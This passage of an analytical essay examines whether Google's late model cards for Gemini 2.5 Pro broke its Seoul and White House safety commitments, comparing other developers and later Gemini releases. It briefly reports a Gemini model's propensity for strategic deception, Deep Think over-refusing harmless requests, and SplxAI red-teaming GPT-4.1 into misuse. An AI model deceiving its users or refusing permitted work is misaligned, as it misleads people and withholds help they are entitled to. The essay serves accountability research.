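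Some press accounts made the promises sound firmer than they were. TIME and Nolan wrote that the signatories had pledged to "publicly report" risk assessments, but in the commitments that phrase applies only to capabilities, limitations and uses.

The commitments cover only "frontier AI", which the companies defined as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. Google advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as better than its rivals, so it could hardly claim that the model did not meet that definition.

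### The promise to report publicly

The preamble contains the closest thing to a request for a model card. In it, the companies affirmed that they would implement "current best practices", including public reporting on a model's capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses.

Google reported capabilities on launch day as benchmark scores. Its main account of the model's limitations came 22 days later and was thin. In the first model card, Google wrote that the model might share general weaknesses of models of its kind, such as making things up and reasoning poorly about causes. Google listed four suitable uses, including advanced coding, but no unsuitable ones.

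Google's defence is fairly good here. A card that appears after three weeks is still a public report. Google also has a general policy on prohibited uses of its AI products, which covers some of what the card left out. The companies didn't promise safety test results in this passage, so the lack of them, the card's most serious omission, doesn't breach it.

The commitments list public reporting itself as the best practice and don't say how quickly developers should do it. A critic could still argue that if the best developers published on release day, a company that promised to follow best practice promised to do the same. Google was slow and gave little detail, but calling that a breach of the wording would be a stretch.

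### Paragraph I: assessing risk before deployment

In Paragraph I, companies make a firm promise that they "will" assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it, and a softer one that their assessments "should" also consider the results of internal and external evaluations, as appropriate.

In the open letter, PauseAI UK summarised this as a promise to conduct "safety tests" before deployment, with input from independent evaluators as appropriate. That summary is a little stronger than the original. The companies promised to assess risks, which need not involve new tests, and they mentioned independent evaluators as an example of a group whose results they might consider.

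On the firm promise, Google very probably did assess the model in some way before 25 March. Its staff had run routine safety tests, and an internal council makes its release decisions. It is less certain that Google had tested the model for dangerous capabilities by then. Google has not published the dates of those tests, and it wrote in its May model card that results for Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence about the new model.

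Inferring a new model's risks from an older model's results is a kind of risk assessment, but a weak one if the new model is much better. Paragraph I also calls for assessments to consider the model's capabilities, which presumably means the capabilities of the model the company is about to deploy. Without the dates, outsiders can't prove or rule out a breach. Anyone could use the model, so Google would have a poor defence if it argued that an "experimental" release wasn't a deployment.

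Google's obvious defence on the soft promise is the phrase "as appropriate", since the text doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate. But according to the technical report, Google chose Gemini 2.5 Pro for external testing because of its jump in capability, so it can't easily argue that such testing was inappropriate.

Google can still argue that its timing complied, because Paragraph I covers a model's whole life and outside tests in May could inform later assessments. The more natural reading is that every assessment, including the one before deployment, should consider outside results, but the words "should" and "as appropriate" stop short of requiring this. Google gave UK AISI the model only after release, which defeated much of the paragraph's purpose but did not clearly break its terms.

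PauseAI reached a similar verdict in its background paper, accusing Google of violating only the "spirit" of paragraph I. It cited Google's first report, which was published almost a month after release and didn't mention external testing. Both facts are about publication, but paragraph I is about assessment, which a company can do on time even if it reports late. Google's later admission about UK AISI is much better evidence, but PauseAI's paper doesn't mention it, presumably because Google hadn't yet made it.

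PauseAI also didn't mention a firmer promise in the preamble. The companies listed "internal and external red-teaming" of frontier models for severe threats among the best practices they would implement, without the qualifier "as appropriate". Google paid outside groups to test Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the only version it has identified them as testing is the one from May, so this promise raises the same timing problem.

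### Which government is Google's home government?

Paragraph I gives "home governments" as an example of outside evaluators. The companies defined the term as the government of the country where an organisation has its headquarters. Google's home government is therefore the US government, as Nolan and Kahn pointed out in April.

Google's home government is better understood as the American one, because the commitments name only Google, and Google DeepMind is a division of that company. The UK government's announcement did list the signatory as "Google / Google DeepMind", and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so its home government would be the British one if it had signed separately.

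This weakens some of the complaints about Google's treatment of UK AISI. Under paragraph I, the institute is at most an independent evaluator, or a body that the US government considers appropriate. Similarly, under paragraph VII, companies that can't publish some details should share them with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments", but the companies judge when that is appropriate. Google may have disappointed UK AISI by handing over the model late, especially after giving it earlier versions of Gemini, but the institute had no special claim to the model under the Seoul text.

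The definition does not affect paragraph VIII, where the companies wrote "governments" rather than "home governments". Google's silence about UK AISI therefore still counts against it under that paragraph.

Google has also left open what role, if any, the American institute played. Nolan and Kahn asked in April about both the British and American institutes. Google's statement to TIME in August covered the British institute and named three private testers, but TIME reported nothing from Google about the American one.

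### Paragraph VII: transparency and its exceptions

In paragraph VII, Google promised to be publicly transparent about how it implements the earlier paragraphs. It published almost none of this information when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. In April it listed the types of test it had run, then added the dangerous-capability results on the 28th.

Google could reply that it had already published its Frontier Safety Framework. The text of the commitments gives this some support, since the companies agreed to publish such a framework to show that they had acted responsibly, and the heading above paragraph VII refers to transparency about their "approaches" to safety.

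But "implementation" normally means carrying out the intentions a framework describes. A framework that predates the model can't show how Google applied it to that model.

The exceptions don't help Google much either. A company may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets, but only if the harm would be out of proportion to the benefit to society. This might justify withholding the questions Google used to test whether the model would help with biological weapons, but not the summary results, which Google published after 34 days and so evidently didn't consider too dangerous or too commercially valuable to release. Neither exception covers unfinished work, and Google didn't invoke either one in the statements that Fortune and TIME quoted.

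The text ends by stating that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Outsiders can't do this for Gemini 2.5 Pro because Google hasn't published the threshold scores. But the companies didn't specify who should be able to make the assessment, and Google's own staff presumably can.

The missing test dates are a better ground for complaint. Paragraph I mainly requires assessment before deployment, so transparency about its implementation should include when the assessment took place. The date would be no use to an attacker and very little use to a competitor.

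The parliamentarians didn't make this complaint; they asked for the dates of outside tests, not Google's own. Google has a tolerable defence for the late results, because it did publish them and paragraph VII sets no deadline. Its only obvious defence for leaving out the dates is that the paragraph doesn't list what transparency must include.

### Paragraph VIII: the role of outsiders

Because paragraph VIII includes the words "if at all", a company can exclude all outsiders from its risk assessments and still comply, but it must say whether it does. When Fortune asked about the two government institutes, Google could have answered "no" or "not yet" without breaking this paragraph. Its statement didn't address the question, and its first model card a week later didn't mention outside testers.

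On the strength of that silence, PauseAI wrote that Google had "explicitly" violated paragraph VIII.

Google's best answer is that paragraph VIII is about a process. The companies promised to explain how outsiders are involved in assessing "their AI models and systems", in the plural, and a company can describe a process once rather than for every model. The companies didn't promise to answer reporters' questions. The White House pledge, by contrast, explicitly covers "all new significant model public releases". The UK government said that the Seoul commitments built on that pledge, so the drafters had an example of a promise about each release and didn't copy it.

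#### Google's report to the OECD

If a general explanation is enough, Google gave a reasonable one on 22 April 2025, four weeks after the release, in a report published through the OECD's process for monitoring the G7 code. Google (2025) wrote that independent groups evaluate its frontier models "where appropriate", design their own tests and report periodically to its internal teams. Google uses their results to reduce risks and improve its own evaluations. For Gemini 1.5, the outside evaluators included subject experts and "a government body". Some groups worked full-time and others for a day or two a week, and they used manual probing and automated tests.

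This explains fairly well how outsiders are usually involved. But Google's answer on outside testing doesn't mention Gemini 2.5, so a reader couldn't tell whether anyone outside the company had tested its newest model. Someone who read about the government body and Gemini 1.5 might well have assumed that a government had also checked Gemini 2.5 Pro before release.

Another passage in the same report shows how a general account can mislead people about a particular release. Google called gradual deployment "a critical risk mitigation" and said it usually tests a model internally, gives it to trusted testers outside the company and then opens it to a small portion of its users. Yet it began offering Gemini 2.5 Pro to all free users within four days of the launch. Google hasn't disclosed whether trusted testers had the model before the launch.

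A general explanation is therefore enough only while it is true of the company's current models. The preamble supports this view, because in it the companies accepted that their approaches might change and promised public updates, with reasons, when they did. If a government body used to test Gemini before release and UK AISI got Gemini 2.5 Pro only afterwards, Google arguably owed the public an update. However, the OECD report doesn't state when the government body tested Gemini 1.5, so Google's practice may not have changed.

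On balance, Google fell short of paragraph VIII in the spring of 2025. It had released its most capable model, and its published documents didn't show whether governments had tested it, even though people were asking. The word "explicitly" is too strong, because the general reading of the paragraph is plausible and Google had met it at least in part. But the governments at Seoul can't have wanted that reading, because it allows a company to describe its usual good practices without disclosing that it may have dropped them for a particular model.

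Paragraph VIII also covers the role of outsiders in judging whether a company's safety framework is adequate and whether the company follows it. The parliamentarians didn't raise this, although it would have been a good question because Google may have released Gemini 2.5 Pro before finishing the tests in its framework.

#### Did the August disclosure put things right?

By the end of August, Google had supplied most of what was missing. In its June technical report, it had described how the outside groups worked. In its statement to TIME, it named three outside testers besides UK AISI and disclosed that UK AISI had received the model after release. Together, these disclosures probably satisfy paragraph VIII even on the stricter reading, since the paragraph doesn't require names or exact dates.

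However, a late explanation doesn't make up for the earlier silence. TIME's article appeared 157 days after the release, when Google had already shut down the March version of the model. By then, it was too late for people to consider government testing before deciding whether to trust that version.

Google could say, without contradicting itself, that it never owed an explanation for this model and gave one in August as a courtesy. But if it did owe one, the explanation was due by April, when reporters asked for it.

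### Does it matter that there was no deadline?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, objected to the letter soon after TIME's article. He argued that Google hadn't necessarily broken a commitment, because a promise to "publicly report" capabilities doesn't require a company to report them at deployment. He thought the White House pledge had the same gap. He accepted that Google might have broken paragraph I, depending on the facts and on what "assess the risks" means. He also disliked the letter's focus on public releases, since he thinks most of the risk comes from companies using their models internally.

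His point about the deadline is correct, but it applies to a phrase that TIME quoted and the letter doesn't use. A defender of the letter pointed him to PauseAI's background paper, which relies on paragraphs I and VIII. The defender added that the letter had understated the problem, because Google had now confirmed that UK AISI did not have the model before release, and if the institute didn't have it, other outside evaluators probably didn't either. On this view, the late report mattered mainly as a sign that Google hadn't tested the model thoroughly in time.

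Stein-Perlman then agreed that, on balance, Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5, though he added that perhaps he just didn't care much about them. The exchange was informal, and he didn't go through the clauses one by one, but his concession carries some weight because he had started out sceptical of the accusation.

Another participant in the discussion answered the deadline point by arguing that people who are promised information assume it will come in time to be useful. Similarly, courts often read a "reasonable time" into contracts that set no date. The Seoul commitments aren't a contract, but it would be odd to apply less common sense to a company's promise because it was voluntary.

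Whether a delay is reasonable depends partly on how long the information stays useful. By that measure, the first card was late and the dangerous-capability results were very late. Google replaced the March preview with a new version after 42 days. It published the card on day 22, just over halfway through that period, and the results on day 34, about four-fifths of the way through.

A decent argument against demanding everything on release day is that staff might rush the evaluations or neglect more important safety work. One contributor to the discussion preferred a limit of a month after release. Google's first card would have met that limit, and its dangerous-capability results would have missed it by three days. But Google could have asked for such a limit when it signed the commitments, and it didn't.

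### Would the White House pledge support a stronger charge?

The White House commitments don't have the ambiguity that helps Google most in the Seoul commitments. The companies promised a report for every significant new release within scope and listed what it should contain, so Google can't answer by describing its usual practice in general terms.

The pledge has no deadline either, as Stein-Perlman noted. But Google still has to identify which document was the report, and both candidates have problems. The first model card lacked much of the required content. The technical report covered the missing subjects, but Google published it only after the model became generally available, which happened 84 days after the release.

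A Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company plans to publish its fuller safety report "once per model family". This may also fall short of the pledge, which calls for a report on each significant release, because a family can contain several. Google could meet the pledge by putting the required contents in each model card, but it didn't do so in the first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The White House text is also firmer on outside testing. Companies committed to both internal and external red-teaming, without the qualifier "as appropriate", and the introduction lists external testing among the steps companies should take before releasing a product to the public. The detailed wording gives Google a partial defence, because it commits companies to developing a testing regime that draws on independent experts for all major releases, and Google has such a programme. But Google has not shown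 that the programme tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before its public release.

Google's best defence under this pledge would be that it didn't cover Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Seoul commitments cover models that at least match the most advanced ones, but the White House pledge covers only models that are "overall more powerful" than the industry frontier. According to *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model beat its leading rivals on seven of 12 benchmarks. Google's first card gives no rival's score on two of the 12, so the model led on seven of the ten where a comparison was possible. Together with its first place on LMArena, this is good evidence that the model was ahead overall when Google released it.

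The March version of Gemini had lost its lead by 9 May, when Google's own model card showed OpenAI's newer o3 beating it on five of the seven benchmarks with scores for both. That shouldn't affect Google's duty to report, because the pledge applies to new releases and the comparison has to be with the models available on release day. Otherwise a developer could escape the duty by delaying its report until a competitor caught up.

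## Was Google's delay unusual among AI developers in 2025?

Late safety reports were fairly common in 2025. OpenAI took a day longer than Google to publish one for its Deep Research tool, xAI seems to have taken about six weeks for Grok 4, and OpenAI decided not to publish one for GPT-4.1. But Google compares badly with OpenAI in how little its first card contained and how many people already had access to the model by then.

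| Release | Date in 2025 | First safety document | Gap in days | Dangerous-capability results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 2 February | System card, 25 February | 23 | Yes |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February (finished version) | Model card | At least 72 for capability results | None by 18 April |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | Model card, 16 April | 22 | Added on day 34 |
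| Meta's Llama 4 | 5 April | Safety report, by 9 April | 4 at most | Names areas of concern |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | Announced the week before 18 April | None by 18 April | About a week at least | None by 18 April |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None planned | No report | No |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | Model card dated 20 August | 42, by the card's date | Yes |

### OpenAI's late report and its missing one

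Deep Research is a ChatGPT tool that searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a report on what it finds. TIME put the delay in publishing the tool's model card at 22 days, the same as Google's, but it was 23 days by OpenAI's own dates.

OpenAI explained the delay the day after the launch, in an update to *Introducing deep research* (2025). It said it would publish a system card when it extended access from Pro subscribers to the cheaper Plus tier. Willison (2025) recorded that Plus users started getting the tool on 25 February, the date on the card. Unlike Google, OpenAI announced when it would publish the card and then did so.

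OpenAI's first audience was also much smaller. Its Pro subscription cost $200 a month and allowed 100 Deep Research queries, while Google was offering Gemini 2.5 Pro to free users within four days. The smaller audience makes OpenAI's delay only slightly easier to defend, because anyone who could pay could use the tool, and the White House pledge has no exception for expensive subscriptions.

While Deep Research users waited, OpenAI disclosed in the same update that it had rated the underlying model "medium" risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to Google's Frontier Safety Framework. Google disclosed nothing comparable about Gemini 2.5 Pro until day 34.

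The two companies published their first documents almost the same length of time after release, but the contents differed greatly. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) rates the tool "medium" risk for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for persuasion and for acting autonomously. This was the first model OpenAI had rated medium for cyberattacks. According to the card, OpenAI may deploy a model only if its risk is medium or lower once safeguards are in place.

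The card also includes adversarial test results and a section on bias. On StrongReject, a standard set of attempts to get past a model's safeguards, the tool avoided unsafe answers 93% of the time, compared with 89% for GPT-4o and 99% for o1. Google's first card had no results on any of these subjects. OpenAI wrote that it had done a final round of capability tests before launch and more safety testing before it widened access, so it could have published much of the card on the first day, but not all of it.

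GPT-4.1 is a different case because OpenAI said it didn't have to publish a report. OpenAI released the GPT-4.1 models on 14 April, and only developers could use them (Willison, 2025, *GPT-4.1*). Nolan reported that OpenAI argued GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because the company's o3 and o4-mini models did better on many benchmarks. When the news site CyberScoop asked about its policy, OpenAI cited a 2023 post that, like the White House pledge, limits its commitment to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier".

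Google could have tried that defence for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it is much stronger for GPT-4.1. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports a score of 54.6% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, well below the 63.8% that Google had claimed for Gemini three weeks earlier.

However, a model that is behind the frontier can still have new safety problems. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* describes tests by SplxAI, a company that attacks AI systems to find their faults. SplxAI set up a financial-advice chatbot with 11 security rules and ran more than 1,000 simulated cases. The chatbot was three times as likely to stray off topic and allow deliberate misuse with GPT-4.1 as with GPT-4o.

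SplxAI had written the chatbot's instructions for the older GPT-4o, so GPT-4.1 may have been at a disadvantage. Adding OpenAI's recommended wording didn't fix the problem, but a new set of instructions, which took four to five hours of work, did better. A safety report was an obvious place to tell businesses switching from GPT-4o about this, and OpenAI had published such reports for earlier models of this kind. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, said people could disagree about whether the tests were needed, but he wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had backed off a commitment.

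### Meta was quick and xAI was slow

Meta was the fastest developer in the table. Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* (2025) gives 5 April as the release date, and on 9 April Nolan and Kahn were already reporting criticism that the company's safety report was too short and vague. Nolan later described the Llama 4 card as about as brief as Google's first one. ConductAtlas, a website that compares technology companies' policies, quotes a passage in which Meta names weapons, child safety and cyberattacks as areas of special attention and describes its work, but gives no results.

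A company can therefore publish a model card promptly and still tell readers very little. If Google had agreed only to the timetable the parliamentarians demanded, it could have met it with a document like Meta's.

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, calling it "the most intelligent model in the world" (xAI, *Grok 4*, 2025). Eight days later the company had still not published a model card, and it didn't answer when Nolan asked whether one existed (*Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, 2025). Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said on X that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI does not appear to have given a public reason for the delay.

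xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the words "Last updated: August 20, 2025", which is 42 days after the release. That wording leaves room for an earlier version. But TIME reported on 29 August that xAI had yet to release any safety report for Grok 4, so either TIME missed the card or xAI posted it later than its date suggests.

Grok 4's test results make the wait harder to excuse. xAI named biology as its area of highest concern. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virus experiments, Grok 4 scored 60% through the developer service and 71% in the consumer version, while human experts scored 22.1%. According to xAI, a high score shows more ability to help with weapons but not necessarily more risk, and the company had added filters for biological and chemical weapons. It hadn't tested for radiological or nuclear risks.

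The card also covers the versions on sale when xAI wrote it. By then, the company had changed the model's instructions after problems in July, so the very good scores for refusing harmful requests may be weak evidence of how the model behaved in the first weeks after release.

### Google's smaller models

Google's record with its Flash models, which are smaller and cheaper than Pro, suggests the Gemini 2.5 Pro delay was not a one-off. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.0 Flash* lists that model as generally available from 5 February, so Google itself labelled it a finished product.

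Yet if Thomas Woodside's complaint, reported by Gülen, was right, Google had still published no dangerous-capability results for the model by 18 April, 72 days later. The model has a card describing its design, but the capability results are missing, and the "experimental" label can't explain that. Google could perhaps have argued that a small model was outside the White House pledge, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.1.

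Gemini 2.5 Flash also had no report by then, about a week after Google announced it. That gap may overstate the delay, because people may not have been able to use the model on the day it was announced. Google later added a note to the card saying it had changed the model's name throughout because the model was now generally available. This implies that a version of the card existed before general availability, which is earlier than Doshi's rule required.

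### Was Google "at worst" third best?

Zach Stein-Perlman objected that the parliamentarians' letter targeted the wrong company. He wrote that Google was at least third best at publishing evaluation results, and that Meta and xAI were far worse.

He was probably right about Meta, at least by the end of August. By then Google had published its much fuller technical report. Meta's card had come out sooner, but it contained too little to be much use to someone who wanted evaluation results.

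The evidence is more mixed for Stein-Perlman's claim that xAI was "far worse". xAI took about 42 days to publish dangerous-capability results and Google took 34, a gap too small to support that description. The Grok 4 card also contained more than Google's first one. xAI's conduct before it published the card supports the claim better. xAI didn't tell Fortune whether it would ever publish a report, while Google had said within about the first week that it would publish one. Nolan also wrote that earlier versions of Grok had come out without published safety tests.

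Stein-Perlman didn't name the two companies he might put ahead of Google, but they were probably OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Nolan, the *Summer 2025 AI Safety Index*, a comparison of the leading developers by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, credited both with improving their transparency. The index also found that none of the major companies was dealing adequately with the risks of advanced AI, and that all were weak on assessing risks and controlling their systems.

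The index is only indirect evidence about broken promises, because it assesses whether companies' safety practices are good enough. A company could score badly while keeping a vague pledge, or have strong practices and still publish its reports late. Ranking companies by compliance would require scoring each one against the text it signed, and the texts differ. According to Nolan, xAI signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones, so it never made the most explicit promise to publish.

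A company's obligations under the Seoul commitments don't depend on how it compares with other developers, such as xAI, so even if Google was third best, that wouldn't answer the letter's criticism. The comparison matters more for deciding which company to criticise first.

### Was it fair to single Google out?

Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK told TIME that his group was also concerned about other apparent violations, but had focused on Google because it was nearby. Location helps explain the choice, since lawmakers have more influence over a company with its headquarters and many of its staff in their country. It can't have been the whole reason, because OpenAI and Meta also have offices in London, and PauseAI UK marched to both in 2026.

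In the discussion with Stein-Perlman, a defender of the letter argued that Meta and xAI already had bad reputations on safety, whereas Google DeepMind's was fairly good and most people didn't know about its lapse. Telling people something new about a trusted company may well do more than repeating what they already believe about a distrusted one. But if campaigners target companies with good reputations because they have more to lose, a company that never builds a good reputation faces less pressure.

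Google's part in the pledges is a better reason for sending it a letter. Google signed both the White House and Seoul commitments, and its researchers helped invent the model card, so it has little reason to complain when people hold it to those standards. However, OpenAI had signed the same two sets of commitments, so this reason also supports a letter to OpenAI.

In August, xAI was the strongest alternative target for PauseAI UK's campaign. It had signed the Seoul commitments, its model had been public for seven weeks, and TIME's reporters knew of no safety report. Elon Musk, who runs the company, has called AI an existential threat since 2014, so the charge of failing to act on his own warnings fits him at least as well as it fits Hassabis. PauseAI UK could have sent the same three demands to both companies. The campaign was selective because it didn't do so, but that doesn't make its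 complaints about Google less accurate.

### Did competition or politics cause the delays?

Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, blamed competition. She told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure on companies to be first and best was "more prevalent than it used to be", and that safety standards were falling across the industry. Kevin Bankston, citing the missing reports, argued that if companies couldn't keep even their most basic promises about transparency, they were "clearly releasing models too quickly".

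Competition is a plausible cause. Developers were releasing rival models within weeks of each other, and Google stressed its lead in its announcements. A company in a hurry may also release a model before finishing its tests, which is the most likely explanation for Google's late capability results. But Wachter and Bankston were interpreting events from outside, and neither cited internal documents or staff who had seen a report delayed to save time.

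Competition alone doesn't explain OpenAI's record. In February the company published a safety report late, and in April it declined to publish one. In August, according to TIME, it released a safety report for GPT-5 on the same day as the model, though it was still competing. Competition may make late reports more tempting, but a leading developer could still publish on time when it chose to.

The political explanation comes mostly from journalists. Nolan and Kahn pointed out that the Trump administration had rescinded a Biden-era order on AI, and that Vice President JD Vance had told the Paris summit in February to put "pro-growth AI policies" ahead of safety. CyberScoop noted that the Republican majority in Congress had almost no interest in substantial regulation. Companies that had made promises to Biden's White House might reasonably have concluded that nobody in Washington would complain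 if they fulfilled them late.

A political explanation fits the timing, but Google had been slow before. According to Woodside, Google published dangerous-capability results in June 2024, about four months after announcing the model they covered, while the administration that had negotiated the pledge was still in office. In 2025, with Trump in office, Google took 34 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison is weak because it rests on one earlier model and measures from that model's announcement, which isn't the same as its general release. Still, anyone who thinks politics slowed Google's reporting needs to explain why the earlier gap was longer.

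## Has Google reported sooner since, and does the law now require it?

Since August 2025, Google has usually published a model card by the day it released a major Gemini model to the public, even when it labelled the model a "preview". It has not promised to keep doing so, but a California law in force since January 2026 requires developers to publish a report by the time they deploy a frontier model.

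### What Google published with each model

| Model | Release | Card | Dangerous-capability results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025, to subscribers | 1 August 2025 | In the card |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025, as a preview | 18 November 2025 | In a separate report dated November 2025 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026, as a preview | 19 February 2026 | Verdicts in the card |
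| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 to selected cyber defenders, 13 October more widely | 13 October 2026 | In a separate report dated October 2026 |

The card dates come from Google DeepMind's list, which shows when the company last published or updated each card. A card last updated on launch day must have existed by then. Argon's date shows only that Google had a card by the wider release.

In May 2025, Google promised to give its Deep Think mode to trusted testers first. It published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) the same day it released the mode to subscribers. The card includes results in all four areas of Google's Frontier Safety Framework. It came out four weeks before the parliamentarians' letter, so the letter can't have prompted it.

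According to the card, Deep Think had crossed the alert threshold for helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Google couldn't yet tell whether it had also reached the critical capability level. Google released it anyway, with extra filters, monitoring for misuse and an internal safety case for why these measures were enough. Google had probably released Gemini 2.5 Pro before finishing its tests too, but with Deep Think it told users the tests were unfinished and took precautions in case the model had reached the critical level. In November, Google reported that further analysis had put Deep Think below that level.

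Google also compared Deep Think's safety scores with those of its direct predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas the first 2.5 Pro card had used a much older model for comparison. The one clear decline was in following instructions while remaining safe, where Deep Think did 9.9% worse. Google attributed this to the model refusing too many harmless requests. However, the Deep Think card did not name the external testers it mentioned in its account of the weapons tests.

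#### Gemini 3 Pro

Google released Gemini 3 Pro as a preview and published its model card the same day. Google could have waited until the production launch under the rule Tulsee Doshi had given TechCrunch in April 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that it includes more essential information than earlier cards, to help developers who build on the model.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) contains the detailed dangerous-capability results. It is dated only by month, so it could have come out up to 12 days after the launch, compared with 34 days for the equivalent Gemini 2.5 Pro results.

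Google reported external testers' findings for each risk area. One group found that the model had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts accepted that users might occasionally encounter such deception, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was poor at stealth and at understanding its own situation.

Google ran some of its tests on a "similar earlier version" of the model, and the external testers ran theirs on that version too. Google then checked that the final version was not materially more capable. This suggests that much of the testing came before the launch, though Google again gave no test dates.

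Google was also changing its tests. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard cyber challenges, up from six for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and crossed the alert threshold. Google concluded that the model remained below the critical level, citing preliminary results in which it finished none of 13 new challenges that simulate complete attacks. Adding harder tests was sensible, because it is difficult to find a model's limits with a test it almost completes. But Google still didn't publish what score on either set would count as reaching the critical level.

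Version 3.0 of the framework also changed the standard for weapons. Under version 2.0, a model reached the critical level if it gave significant help towards causing mass casualties. Under version 3.0, that help must lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Deep Think had crossed the alert threshold under version 2.0, but Gemini 3 Pro did not cross it under version 3.0, even though it did better than Deep Think on some biology questions.

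Google argues that the new standard is closer to real-world harm. It had begun to consider evidence such as a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which compared novices doing laboratory work with help from AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, to novices who had only the internet. Such a trial is much better evidence than a test of knowledge. But estimating expected harm takes more judgment than scoring a test, and outsiders can't tell how much of the improved verdict came from the model rather than the new definition.

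#### Gemini 3.1 and 3.5

Google reported less on its next models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the architecture and training data, because Google built the newer model on the older one. The card does include conclusions about critical capability levels, according to ConductAtlas's record. But as of July 2026, Google DeepMind's safety page listed a full safety report for only one model, Gemini 3 Pro.

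By then Google had also released Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*, dated 19 May 2026, describes the model as based on Gemini 3 Flash. Kevin Bankston had worried in April 2025 that Google would publish its fuller report only once per model family. Google has published a card for each of these models, but seems to have published the fuller report only for the first. This makes sense if the later models differ little from the first, but readers mostly have to take Google's word that they do.

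Google planned to release a Gemini 3.5 Pro but moved on to Gemini 4 without doing so, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*.

#### Gemini 4

Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and at first gave it only to trusted cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*. It opened the model to developers on 13 October, Playtech's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon, un model AI* reported. The same day, it updated the model card and published a safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). This sequence is close to the staged release Google could have used in March 2025.

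Google DeepMind's 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the full results. Google wrote that it couldn't rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons. It said it had expanded its reporting because capabilities were advancing quickly and managing the risks required more public transparency and accountability.

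In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz welcomed the length but found the report frustrating. He often couldn't tell what a score meant. He also complained that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. The 14-page card's only account of the red-teaming outcome is that it met the "required launch thresholds". Google's critics made very similar complaints in April 2025 about a much shorter document.

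Google released a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October, again to selected cyber defenders first (Khaleej Times, *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus*, 2026). It widened access on 10 November, according to Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026). A version of Google DeepMind's list of model cards has one dated 5 November but none for Carbon, so the first users apparently had the model for at least eight days before a card appeared there. Playtech noted that Google hadn't yet released full technical documentation. This doesn't show that the card was late for the wider release.

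Google next released Gemini 4 Neon, which was immediately available to developers and to subscribers on two of its paid plans, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. It replaced Argon and was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Argon had therefore been open to developers for only about five weeks. At that pace, a 22-day wait for a model card would last for more than half of a model's time as a current product.

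### Did Google meet the letter's three demands?

Of the parliamentarians' demands, Google has come closest to meeting the first, a definition of deployment that covers any publicly accessible model. In version 3.1 of its framework, dated 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind defines external deployments as releases to "entities outside of Google", including the broader public. The definition contains no exception for experimental or preview models.

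The definition matters because Google now also says that it assesses a new frontier model for critical capabilities before its first external deployment. If this rule had applied in March 2025, Google would have had to finish assessing Gemini 2.5 Pro by March 25. It could not have relied on results for Gemini 2.0 unless it had treated the new model as a later version of the old one. Google repeats the assessment for later versions only if the model has become materially more capable in a way that could undermine the case for accepting its risks.

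Google may also skip the assessment for "low-risk" deployments, such as a release to a few trusted testers, if an internal body accepts the remaining risk. It limits this category to small, private releases, so the March 2025 release wouldn't have qualified. The Fairwind Program is harder to classify because it is private but has 650 partners, including Accenture and CrowdStrike, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*. Google doesn't seem to have used the exception for Argon, since it published a full assessment two weeks later.

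But the definition applies to testing, not publishing. Google hasn't met the second demand, for a timetable for safety reports. The disclosure section in version 3.1 of its framework is much the same as in version 2.0. Google still doesn't promise to publish test results at all, so it could go back to publishing model cards three weeks late without breaking the framework.

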